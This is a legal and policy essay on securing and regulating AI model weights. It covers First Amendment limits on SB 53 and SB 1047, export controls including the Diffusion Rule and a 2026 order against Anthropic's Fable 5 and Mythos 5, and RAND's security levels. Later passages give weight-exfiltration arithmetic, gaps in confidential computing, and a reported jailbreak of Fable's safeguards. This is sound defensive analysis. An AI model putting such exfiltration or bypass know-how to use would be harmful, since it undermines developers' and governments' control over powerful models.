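No developer appears to have sued over SB 53. In Tech Policy Press's *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, supporters of California's training data law call xAI's case the first challenge to a transparency law as applied to the AI industry.

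xAI has also sued Colorado over a law requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, its complaint treats the development of a model as expressive. That is close to Dean Ball's theory, and a court that accepted it might hear the same argument against a duty of reasonable care to guard weights.

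### Would a framework survive?

Larkfield could challenge SB 53's publication duty much as xAI challenged the training-data law. The duty requires Larkfield to publish its framework, so a federal court in California would start from strict scrutiny unless the framework is commercial speech.

Weight security is less relevant to a sale than training data is. A buyer may want to know what model A learned from, but a theft of A's weights would mostly endanger people who never bought anything. Customers do have some stake in security, since a hospital that paid Larkfield to fine-tune A on patient records would not want a thief to extract them from the stolen weights. A court could still decide that the framework concerns public safety rather than a transaction. California would then have to show that requiring publication was the least restrictive way to protect the public, which would be difficult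 because it could ask for the same document in confidence.

If the framework is commercial speech, its security topic is fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. A statement that two officers approve every copy of A's weights is a factual description of Larkfield's own practice, not a position in a political dispute. The catastrophic-risk topics are more open to challenge, because experts disagree about that risk at least as much as about the chemicals in the cancer-warning cases. California would answer that it asks Larkfield to describe its own methods and does not tell it what to conclude.

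The right to redact helps California defend the duty by making it less burdensome. But if Larkfield blacks out most of its security section, California will find it harder to show that publishing the rest directly advances safety.

If a court struck out only the duty to publish, California would need another way to learn what Larkfield had promised. The Supreme Court described one in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), when it struck down a rule requiring professional fundraisers to tell donors what share of their money reached the charity. The Court suggested that the state could collect the figures and publish them itself.

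### Reporting a theft in confidence

A duty to report to an official, which is how California already receives theft reports, is easier to defend than a duty to address the public. The best authority is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon required drug companies to report certain price increases, and the reasons for them, to a state agency, which could publish anything that was not a protected trade secret. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny.

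The judges also said they would have preferred a more lenient rule, although they did not need to adopt it. Under that rule, a report to the government would face strict scrutiny only if it had to contain something like a political or ideological statement. Two other federal appeals courts have upheld reporting duties on similar reasoning, one for a tax form on large cash payments and the other for investment managers' quarterly reports of their holdings.

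A report that someone copied A's weights on March 3 contains no ideology. It resembles the reports that medical device makers file when a device injures a patient. Keeping it confidential protects Larkfield's business, but confidentiality alone doesn't take a report outside the First Amendment. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that online businesses give opinions, in confidential reports, on how their services might harm children.

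A theft-reporting rule could come closer to that case if it made the developer give an opinion. SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, would have required a report only if a theft "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, so the developer would first have had to assess the danger. That technical judgement is much less sensitive than deciding what is harmful to children. Still, a duty triggered by the copying itself would require only facts, and Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to limit public disclosure requirements to facts.

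The Supreme Court may still change the rules on reports. The drug companies have asked it to review the Oregon decision, and xAI filed a brief in the case in March 2026, according to the Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Sean O'Day* (2026). Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that in June the Court asked for the federal government's views on whether to take the case.

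### SB 1047 and open models

A security law can make a company speak, through disclosure duties, and can also keep it from releasing a model. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contained both kinds of duty and covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing to train.

Its security duty was stronger than SB 53's. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to put in place reasonable protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to be appropriate to the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", which are expert, well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services.

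The duty applied to the model and to all "derivatives controlled by the developer". The bill defined derivatives to include exact copies, so if Larkfield posted model B and a stranger downloaded it, the stranger's file would have been a derivative that Larkfield did not control. Larkfield would have had to secure its own copies but not the stranger's.

The bill also required a developer to be able to shut its models down promptly. This alarmed people who publish open models, because nobody can switch off a file on someone else's computer. They had some reason to worry, because an earlier draft defined a shutdown to include "a covered model" without saying that the developer had to control it, though it included only those derivatives the developer controlled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured them in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of that draft, that downloaded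 models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The final text removed the doubt by limiting the duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer".

The bill could still affect some copies outside a developer's control. It required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a model, if the customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model. A stranger running B on such a cluster could have lost access to the machines without any involvement from Larkfield.

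A separate clause limited publication. It barred a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The clause applied to both hosted and open models, but it was harder for an open developer to satisfy because Larkfield could not monitor B's users and the bill required Larkfield's testing procedure to address modifications such as removing safeguards.

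The definition of derivative could also be read to cover a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That reading would have excluded the cheap retraining that can remove a model's safeguards. The minimum looks like a drafting error, since the earlier draft had none. This reading might not have helped Larkfield, because the prohibition also applied if B itself materially enabled the harm.

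The bar did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so Larkfield would not have had to hold B back for repeating what is in a library book. Larkfield would have judged the risk itself, without needing an official's approval, though the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction or a penalty.

| SB 1047 duty | Effect on hosted model A | Effect on open model B |
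|---|---|---|
| Protect against theft and tampering | Full duty | Only for copies Larkfield controls |
| Be able to shut down | Full duty | Only for copies Larkfield controls |
| Report theft, escape or accidental release that raises the risk of critical harm | Full duty | Full duty before posting; posting B deliberately is not an accidental release |
| Do not make available at unreasonable risk | Could stop Larkfield from opening the service | Could stop Larkfield from posting the weights |

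A court could therefore have struck down the bar as applied to open weights without disturbing the security duty.

### Three ways to draft the duty

SB 1047 separated the two kinds of rule according to who controls a copy. SB 53 relies instead on the words "unreleased", "unauthorized" and "transfer". "Unreleased" determines when the security duty ends, and "unauthorized" leaves open whose permission counts. "Transfer" determines which movements of the weights need that permission, and it could include posting them, lending them to a university or storing them on rented computers.

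Suppose that Congress is choosing between three clauses for a federal law.

| Clause | Wording | May Larkfield post B? |
|---|---|---|
| Ends on release | A developer shall take reasonable measures to prevent unauthorised transfer of a covered model's weights until it deliberately makes them available to the public. | Yes, whenever it chooses |
| Silent on release | A developer shall take reasonable measures to prevent unauthorised transfer of a covered model's weights. | Probably, but the text does not settle it |
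| Certificate | A developer shall not make a covered model's weights available to the public until an accredited auditor has certified its security. | Only with the auditor's approval |

The clause that ends on release imposes only a security duty. The duty ends only if the weights are released "deliberately," so Larkfield could not leave B on an open server and then argue that the leak had ended its duty. Congress might add that only someone with authority to act for the company can decide to release them, since otherwise an employee who posted A in anger might also end the duty. Sending B to twenty university laboratories would not count as a release to the public, so Larkfield would still have to guard its own copies.

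The effect of the silent clause depends on the meaning of "unauthorised". A court would probably read it as "without the developer's permission", its ordinary meaning when the developer owns the file. Courts also prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem, where the words allow it. But an agency might issue a regulation that treats a transfer as authorised only if the developer has checked the recipient's identity. Nobody can do that for a file that anyone may download, so the regulation would ban open release even though Congress never voted for a ban.

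Even without such a regulation, it would never be clear when the silent clause stopped applying. Larkfield's lawyers might advise it to keep B private until a court had ruled, and if Larkfield gave up publishing because the law was vague, it would lose as much as if it had obeyed a ban. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence providing that a transfer is authorised if the developer permits it.

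The certificate clause is a publication limit because Larkfield cannot post B until someone else approves, even though the auditor reviews only Larkfield's security and not what B can do. The clause also fits its purpose badly. Security measures protect B while it is secret, but Larkfield is about to give B away, so the clause would hold back the one model whose weights no longer need guarding.

Preventing tampering is one good reason the government could offer for the certificate. If an insider planted hidden behaviour in B before release, everyone who downloaded B would get it. But Congress could address that risk more narrowly, for example by requiring Larkfield to log every change to B's weights and to post a digital signature so that users can check that their copy is authentic. Under intermediate scrutiny, a court would ask why those steps were not enough.

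California's legislators faced this choice with SB 1047. The draft that the Assembly committee analysed in June 2024 would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before making a model available. The committee said that the bill did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". No official would have approved each model, but a developer could not have released one without the certificate. By August, the legislature had replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, and a bad audit no longer automatically blocked a release.

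### Staff, outside researchers and secrecy

A security law also affects people who work with the weights and may want to talk about them. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so Larkfield can decide on its own who may copy A's weights and can ask its staff to sign confidentiality agreements. A statute that requires Larkfield to do these things can raise a First Amendment question.

A statute that limits copying of the weights to people who need them for their work is easy to defend. It prevents nobody from speaking, and an engineer has no right to take the employer's files home. A rule that excluded anyone who had campaigned for open models would be much harder to defend, because it would punish people for their opinions. Rules that exclude foreign staff come mainly from export law.

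Outside researchers are a harder case, because Larkfield may want to share A with them. Suppose it agrees to lend a copy to a university laboratory that studies deception in AI models. If the statute allows sharing with Larkfield's permission, the loan can go ahead. If it requires outsiders to work on Larkfield's premises and take no copies, it blocks a loan that both sides want. That rule is a small limit on publication, and it cannot be defended against a challenge by arguing that nobody wants to publish.

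The rule would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, since it applies to every outsider regardless of opinion, and the laboratory can still run its experiments and publish its findings. A rule that let Larkfield or an agency approve the findings before publication would be much harder to justify, because an article on how a model deceives its users usually cannot help a thief the way weights can.

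Secrecy rules raise a similar problem for employees. A law may surely forbid them to reveal passwords or the layout of a secure server room, but one that forbade them ever to mention a theft would restrict speech on a matter of great public concern. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not permanently forbid a grand jury witness to repeat his own testimony. An engineer challenging a ban on mentioning a theft would have a weaker case, because the witness knew the facts before he testified, whereas the engineer learned about the theft through a confidential job.

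Whistleblower protections limit a company's secrecy but do not end it. In June 2024, current and former staff of leading AI companies complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that the companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks. SB 1047 would have barred developers from using employment contracts to prevent staff from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. An employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the act's main requirements, including the security duty, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if no one had broken a law.

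SB 1047 protected more people than SB 53 does. It covered employees generally, not only those who manage safety risks, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who helped manage the risk of critical harm. An adviser who noticed that Larkfield had stopped logging access to A could have told the state and been protected from retaliation.

These protections cover reports to officials but not to the press. The bill let the Attorney General publish a complaint if that served the public interest, after removing confidential material and anything likely to endanger public safety. This gives the public some chance of hearing about poor security without giving thieves a list of weaknesses. A federal version should also specify what a whistleblower may hand over. Access logs and internal emails can prove that Larkfield broke its own rules, but sending the weights themselves would create another copy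 for someone to steal.

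## Export controls on closed weights

Export control is a third way to regulate weights. Unlike a security duty, it can stop transfers that a developer wants to make, such as sending model A to a data centre in Brazil or letting a foreign engineer work on it. But export law has usually not applied to published material. Larkfield could therefore need a licence to send A to one company abroad, but none to post B for everyone, including that company.

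### Exports, releases and published software

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly deal with civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. They apply to almost everything in the United States, but most exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

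The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines exports to include sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, so emailing a file to Toronto is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, roughly, someone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the rule covers an engineer on a work visa but not a colleague with a green card.

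A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes it on to a foreign person in speech or writing. An Indian engineer at Larkfield who walks past the servers that hold A learns nothing about its weights, so Larkfield has released nothing to her. If she opens the weights and studies them, a release has probably happened.

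Sending or storing an unclassified file under strong end-to-end encryption does not count as an export, provided nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. Having access to the encrypted file does not count as a release either. But giving someone the key, knowing that it will release the file, requires the same permission as giving them the file. A company that encrypts its closed weights and guards the keys, as a security duty might require, would also have fewer export problems.

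The export regulations mostly do not apply to published software. The exclusion in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* covers unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is one of the listed examples. B would no longer be subject to export control if Larkfield let anyone download and share it, but the exclusion might not apply if Larkfield forbade people who downloaded B to pass copies on. The exclusion generally would not cover a copy lent privately to a foreign laboratory, unless Larkfield sent it as part of a plan to publish.

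The exclusion has two exceptions. Published encryption software remains controlled unless it meets certain conditions, and published files ready to load into a machine that makes a gun also remain controlled. The encryption exception comes from the rules that Bernstein and Junger challenged, and the gun exception covers the kind of files Defense Distributed publishes. Export law has come into conflict with the First Amendment mainly where the government refused to exempt published code.

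### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its first control on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS would normally approve exports to 18 listed destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and normally refuse them elsewhere. It argued that this strictness was justified because the weights would be difficult to stop from spreading further after even one diversion.

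Much ordinary business would not have needed a licence. An exception allowed a company headquartered in the United States or a listed destination to store weights in most countries if it adopted specified security measures. The rule also exempted deemed exports to people who worked for such companies. Larkfield could have kept its Indian engineer, or a Chinese one, on the team that trained A. But the rule covered weights that foreign developers had trained on chips subject to American export law.

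The security measures, which had a compliance date of January 2026, made the rule partly a duty to secure weights. A related scheme let approved foreign data centres import large numbers of advanced chips if they accepted "concrete, verifiable, and robust" security measures. But an export rule applies to copies abroad, so it would not have governed how Larkfield guarded A in California.

Like the EU's Code of Practice, the rule left out closed models that were behind the best published one, since nobody would need to steal them. The control list expressed this in terms of training. Let C be the number of operations used to train a closed model, and N the number needed to train a model that matches the best published one on widely used benchmarks. The rule controlled the closed model only if

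C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ N.

If N was 3 × 10²⁶ and Larkfield had trained A on 2 × 10²⁶ operations, this control would not have applied to A. The test measured the amount of computation used in training rather than ability, so if Larkfield had trained A unusually efficiently, A could have been better than every open model and still fallen outside the control. People could also train a published model further and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training did not exceed 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of N, whichever was higher (7.5 × 10²⁵ in this example).

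Published weights were exempt at any size. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now, and promised to keep monitoring them.

BIS justified the exemption by its costs and benefits, but the exemption also avoided the question at the centre of the encryption cases. Bernstein and Junger needed a licence to publish their code, whereas the Diffusion Rule let anyone publish weights without one, so a developer that wanted to publish could not complain of a prior restraint. A developer that wanted to send closed weights to a customer could still have raised a speech claim, but a much weaker one.

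The exemption left a large gap. Larkfield would have needed a licence to sell A's weights to a Brazilian bank and would probably have been refused one. But it could have published the same weights without a licence, and anyone, including the bank and the Chinese army, could have downloaded them. The rule relied on developers' commercial interest in secrecy, since few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid a licence application. Developers whose business was giving models away had no such interest. Each better open model would also have raised N, which would have freed more closed models from control. And because BIS imposed no new restrictions on apps and APIs, foreign users could have kept using even the most advanced models through a hosted service.

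The rule never had much practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce formally removed it, though writers often date its end to the announcement. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case.

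The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finished removing the Diffusion Rule only on November 19, 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule also restricts exports of chips to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. This restriction targets remote use of chips and does not replace the control on weights.

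### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government first used export law against an AI model to restrict hosted access. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). That Friday evening, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the order, which told the company to suspend access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". This included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

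Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including American customers and the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models for the British government.

The two sides disagreed about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

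Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS can send these letters privately, without a public rulemaking, and had used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

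Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that neither of the two legal provisions cited in the letter was an obvious fit. The first was a regulation about military-intelligence uses and users connected with certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. The second was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It is closer to the government's concern but leaves open whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

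The Diffusion Rule, still technically law in June 2026, would not have provided the missing authority, because it would have allowed most of what the letter stopped. It did not restrict API access, and it exempted foreign employees of American companies.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing its security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

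### Does answering a prompt release a model?

The letter covered both "sending or taking" the models out of the country and releasing them to foreign nationals. Neither fits very well when someone in Toronto sends a prompt to Larkfield, because only A's answer travels to Canada, not its weights or source code.

BIS's past statements support the view that prompting a model is not a release. Harvard Law Review notes that in 2016 BIS said theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A deemed export requires a release, so if prompting is not a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign nationals inside the United States.

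Commerce could reply that access gives away more than individual answers. A foreign laboratory can use distillation to train its own model on A's answers and copy some of A's abilities. But ordinary software carries a similar risk. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. It would be odd if the possibility of laborious reconstruction mattered for models but not for other programs.

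Another theory is that some of the answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some equipment and software for cyberattacks are controlled. As Rozenshtein points out, an answer containing such information could count as controlled technology, and it plainly reaches the user. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify also blocking harmless ones, such as help with a Canadian's contract, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the two, which the parties disputed. The letter also named the models rather than any kind of answer.

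Congress seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. There would have been little need for the bill if every prompt from abroad already counted as an export.

The government has a much better case when a foreign person handles the weights directly. Rozenshtein argues that export controls apply most clearly to weights because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review agrees that access to them is probably a release.

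Larkfield could still argue that weights resemble object code. If a court agreed, showing A's weights to a foreign engineer in California would not be a deemed export, though sending them to India would still be an export. BIS classed weights as technology in the Diffusion Rule but has now repealed that classification. But the more Larkfield's weights resemble unreadable object code, the harder it becomes to argue under the First Amendment that they communicate ideas.

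Controlling direct access also has a practical drawback. Leading developers employ many foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein warns that the June order could have excluded some of the people best able to fix the fault that worried the government.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government over the order in Washington, D.C., on June 23. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion's product relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to set aside the order and planned to seek an injunction against it in the meantime.

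Legion argued, among other things, that the models and their answers were "informational materials" under the Berman Amendment. That law bars the government from using the president's emergency power to impose economic sanctions to block trade in materials such as books and films, even with a hostile country. It protects some of the same interests as the First Amendment, but a plaintiff who relies on it does not have to prove that a model is constitutionally protected speech.

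The argument had two weaknesses. First, the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act, but the Berman Amendment limits a different statute. Second, the Treasury's sanctions rules apply the exemption only to materials that already exist, and a model writes a new answer for each request. A stored library of A's past answers would fit the exemption better than live access to A.

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used the exclusion for published software instead. That seems doubtful for a hosted model, because the exclusion depends on the public being able to obtain the software and pass it on, and the millions of people who could use Fable 5 could do neither.

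Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion withdrew its case before the court ruled. No court has therefore decided whether a prompt from abroad is an export, or whether the government can use export law to switch off a hosted model.

### How exposed each act is to a speech challenge

Rules about weights differ in how easily someone could challenge them under the First Amendment. The ranking below assumes that each rule is otherwise lawful and applies to all developers alike.

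| What Larkfield does | What a rule might require | Exposure to a speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Guards A's weights | Encryption and limits on copying | Very low |
| Sends A's weights abroad privately | An export licence | Low |
| Shows A's weights to foreign staff in the United States | A deemed-export licence | Low to moderate |
| Hosts A for foreign users | A licence, or an end to access | Moderate to high |
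| Publishes B's weights | A licence, or no publication | Highest |

A private export has a willing sender and a willing recipient, so the government can no longer argue that nobody wants to share the file. It still has good precedent in *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), where the Ninth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge by an engineer convicted of trying to send naval technical data to China. If Larkfield is only copying A to its own servers in Brazil, it is not communicating with anyone.

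A licence rule for showing weights to foreign staff is a little more open to a First Amendment challenge, because the researchers are in the United States, where they have free-speech rights, and may study and discuss the weights. Such discussion is closer to the exchange among programmers that *Junger* protected. Export law avoids many such conflicts by excluding university teaching and the results of fundamental research, so a licence rule would usually affect work that a company already keeps secret.

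Restrictions on hosting are harder to classify. A's users receive sentences, which are much easier to recognise as speech than a file of numbers, and both Larkfield and the users want the exchange. However, a licence requirement for foreign access need not affect Americans, although the Fable order did. That order would also have been more vulnerable to challenge than the table suggests, because it applied to one company already in litigation with the government. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

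A restriction on publication remains the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge, because requiring a licence to publish is the classic prior restraint and would keep B from readers at home as well as abroad. BIS's export rules exclude published software, except for encryption software and files for making guns. BIS could turn an export control into a restriction on publication with a short amendment adding model weights to those exceptions.

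## How well weights can be protected

A duty to secure weights is useful only if companies can stop thieves. Companies can probably stop most criminals with existing measures, but they probably can't yet stop the most capable foreign intelligence services. The people working on that problem hope to have defences ready by 2028 or 2029.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts protection into five security levels according to the attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, and lists 38 ways to get at the weights, from stolen passwords to bribery.

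| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main safeguards it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, access logs, a second login step, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, physical security keys for staff, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies, several approvals for each new one, restricted software for using the weights, background checks |
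| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated networks or special tamper-proof hardware, armed guards, constant supervision |

The difference between SL4 and SL5 depends partly on how much a state wants a particular model. The leading agencies can run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but they save their best people and methods for a handful of targets.

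Each level combines a goal, such as stopping criminal syndicates, with the measures that RAND's experts thought were the minimum for reaching it. A company can adopt most of these measures and still miss the goal, because a thief needs only one way in. If Larkfield encrypts model A perfectly but leaves an unencrypted copy on an old test server, a thief can steal that copy.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

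### How the safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is to keep fewer copies. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2. At SL3, Larkfield would keep A in a few central places, and no employee could make another copy alone. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve copying A to a new data centre.

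Fewer people should have access, too. RAND suggests that at SL3 no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Some of its experts wanted to limit access of any kind to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Most researchers need to use the weights but don't need the file. Larkfield can give them software that takes a prompt and returns an answer, or that carries out a training step. This software is hard to design because even a tool that shows one weight at a time could be run repeatedly until someone had the whole model. RAND notes that many popular research tools give full access to the weights, so a company moving to SL3 would have to replace or restrict them.

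If two people must approve changes to the code that guards the weights, a thief can't succeed by bribing or hacking just one of them. Anthropic included two-party authorisation among the protections it announced in May 2025.

Encryption usually protects a file in storage or as it crosses a network. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and someone who controls the machine could copy them then. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting the weights only inside an isolated part of the processor. That part keeps the key, runs only code Larkfield has approved, and releases only the model's answers. It can also prove that it is running that code before Larkfield sends it any weights. Larkfield could then rent machines without trusting everyone who works for the cloud company.

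RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, but in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, identifies remaining gaps. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

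Companies also vet their staff, since someone still has to run these systems. At SL3, everyone gets a background check, and people with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. Colleagues can also help by noticing warning signs. RAND cites a Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

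Equipment can be compromised before it arrives, so at SL4 a company checks the code in its hardware. At SL5, it buys only from suppliers recommended by highly reliable experts, such as those in the national security agencies. It also keeps research copies of the weights on a network with no outside connection, in guarded rooms where nobody works alone.

### How long a copy would take

Weights are much larger than most of the secrets companies protect, which helps the defender. If a thief needs S gigabytes and the company lets out at most R gigabytes a month, copying takes at least

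t = S ÷ R months.

Suppose A has a trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2,000 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send the whole file in about 27 minutes. Larkfield instead limits each of 50 researchers to one gigabyte of output a month, figures RAND uses as examples. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could take 50 gigabytes a month.

A thief may not need the whole file. Rounding each weight to four bits, or half a byte, often leaves a model working fairly well. Some models also consist of partly separate components, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities.

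| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|
| The full file | 2,000 GB | 40 months |
| A four-bit copy | 500 GB | 10 months |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 125 GB | 2.5 months |

RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's size. At SL4, it suggests that hardware should limit all outgoing data to around 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a useful size of 200 gigabytes, the limit would be 10 gigabytes a year. Even the smallest copy in the table would then take twelve and a half years to send out, by which time A would be badly out of date.

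A popular hosted model is harder to protect this way because it has to send answers to its users. If a million users each receive ten answers a day of two kilobytes each, A sends out 20 gigabytes a day. A thief who took over all of that traffic could remove the four-bit copy in 25 days, but customers would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief who used only 1 percent of it would need almost seven years. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* similarly argues that even if a company can't set its cap low enough to rule out theft, the attacker has to control a substantial share of the outgoing traffic, which is itself an obstacle.

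RAND's experts debated whether such caps work and how much they would hinder legitimate users. Anthropic has introduced preliminary caps, which also help it detect and block unusual traffic. Caps would become much less useful if small models gained dangerous abilities. They also don't prevent distillation, which US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of using on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

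### What SL5 would take

The draft SL5 standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with government specialists and security engineers from leading AI companies. The standard assumes an attack comparable to one by a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The draft would keep a company's most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the internet. Any system that touches the weights would sit in a "weight enclave" inside a single building, run only tested and signed code, and have a physical limit on outgoing data. The rooms would have interlocking doors and shielding against radio emissions, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

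This arrangement suits a company that uses its best model internally, for instance to automate AI research, which is the draft's main concern. It doesn't suit A, which customers reach over the internet. For hosted models, RAND proposed a tamper-proof module that would hold the weights and answer prompts but be unable to release the file. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists designing and building one as a priority.

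Other parts of SL5 are also missing or uncertain. No one has set the limits on outgoing data, and chips with all the required protections may not be available in time. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private employer can vet staff well enough without government help, or that a company's certification of its own buildings provides much assurance. Training one model across several sites may become impractical, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives.

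Much of the delay comes from work that companies can't speed up later. Chipmakers have to design security features before they manufacture a chip, and secure buildings take years to plan. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The draft gives no total cost, but RAND's staffing figures give a rough idea of what the lower levels would cost. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is more, and SL4 calls for about a hundred people. If each person cost Larkfield $300,000 a year, the smaller team would cost $7.2 million and the larger one $30 million, or 6 percent of its $500 million revenue. Larkfield would also have to pay for separate facilities and accept slower research, and RAND's experts disagreed most about such measures.

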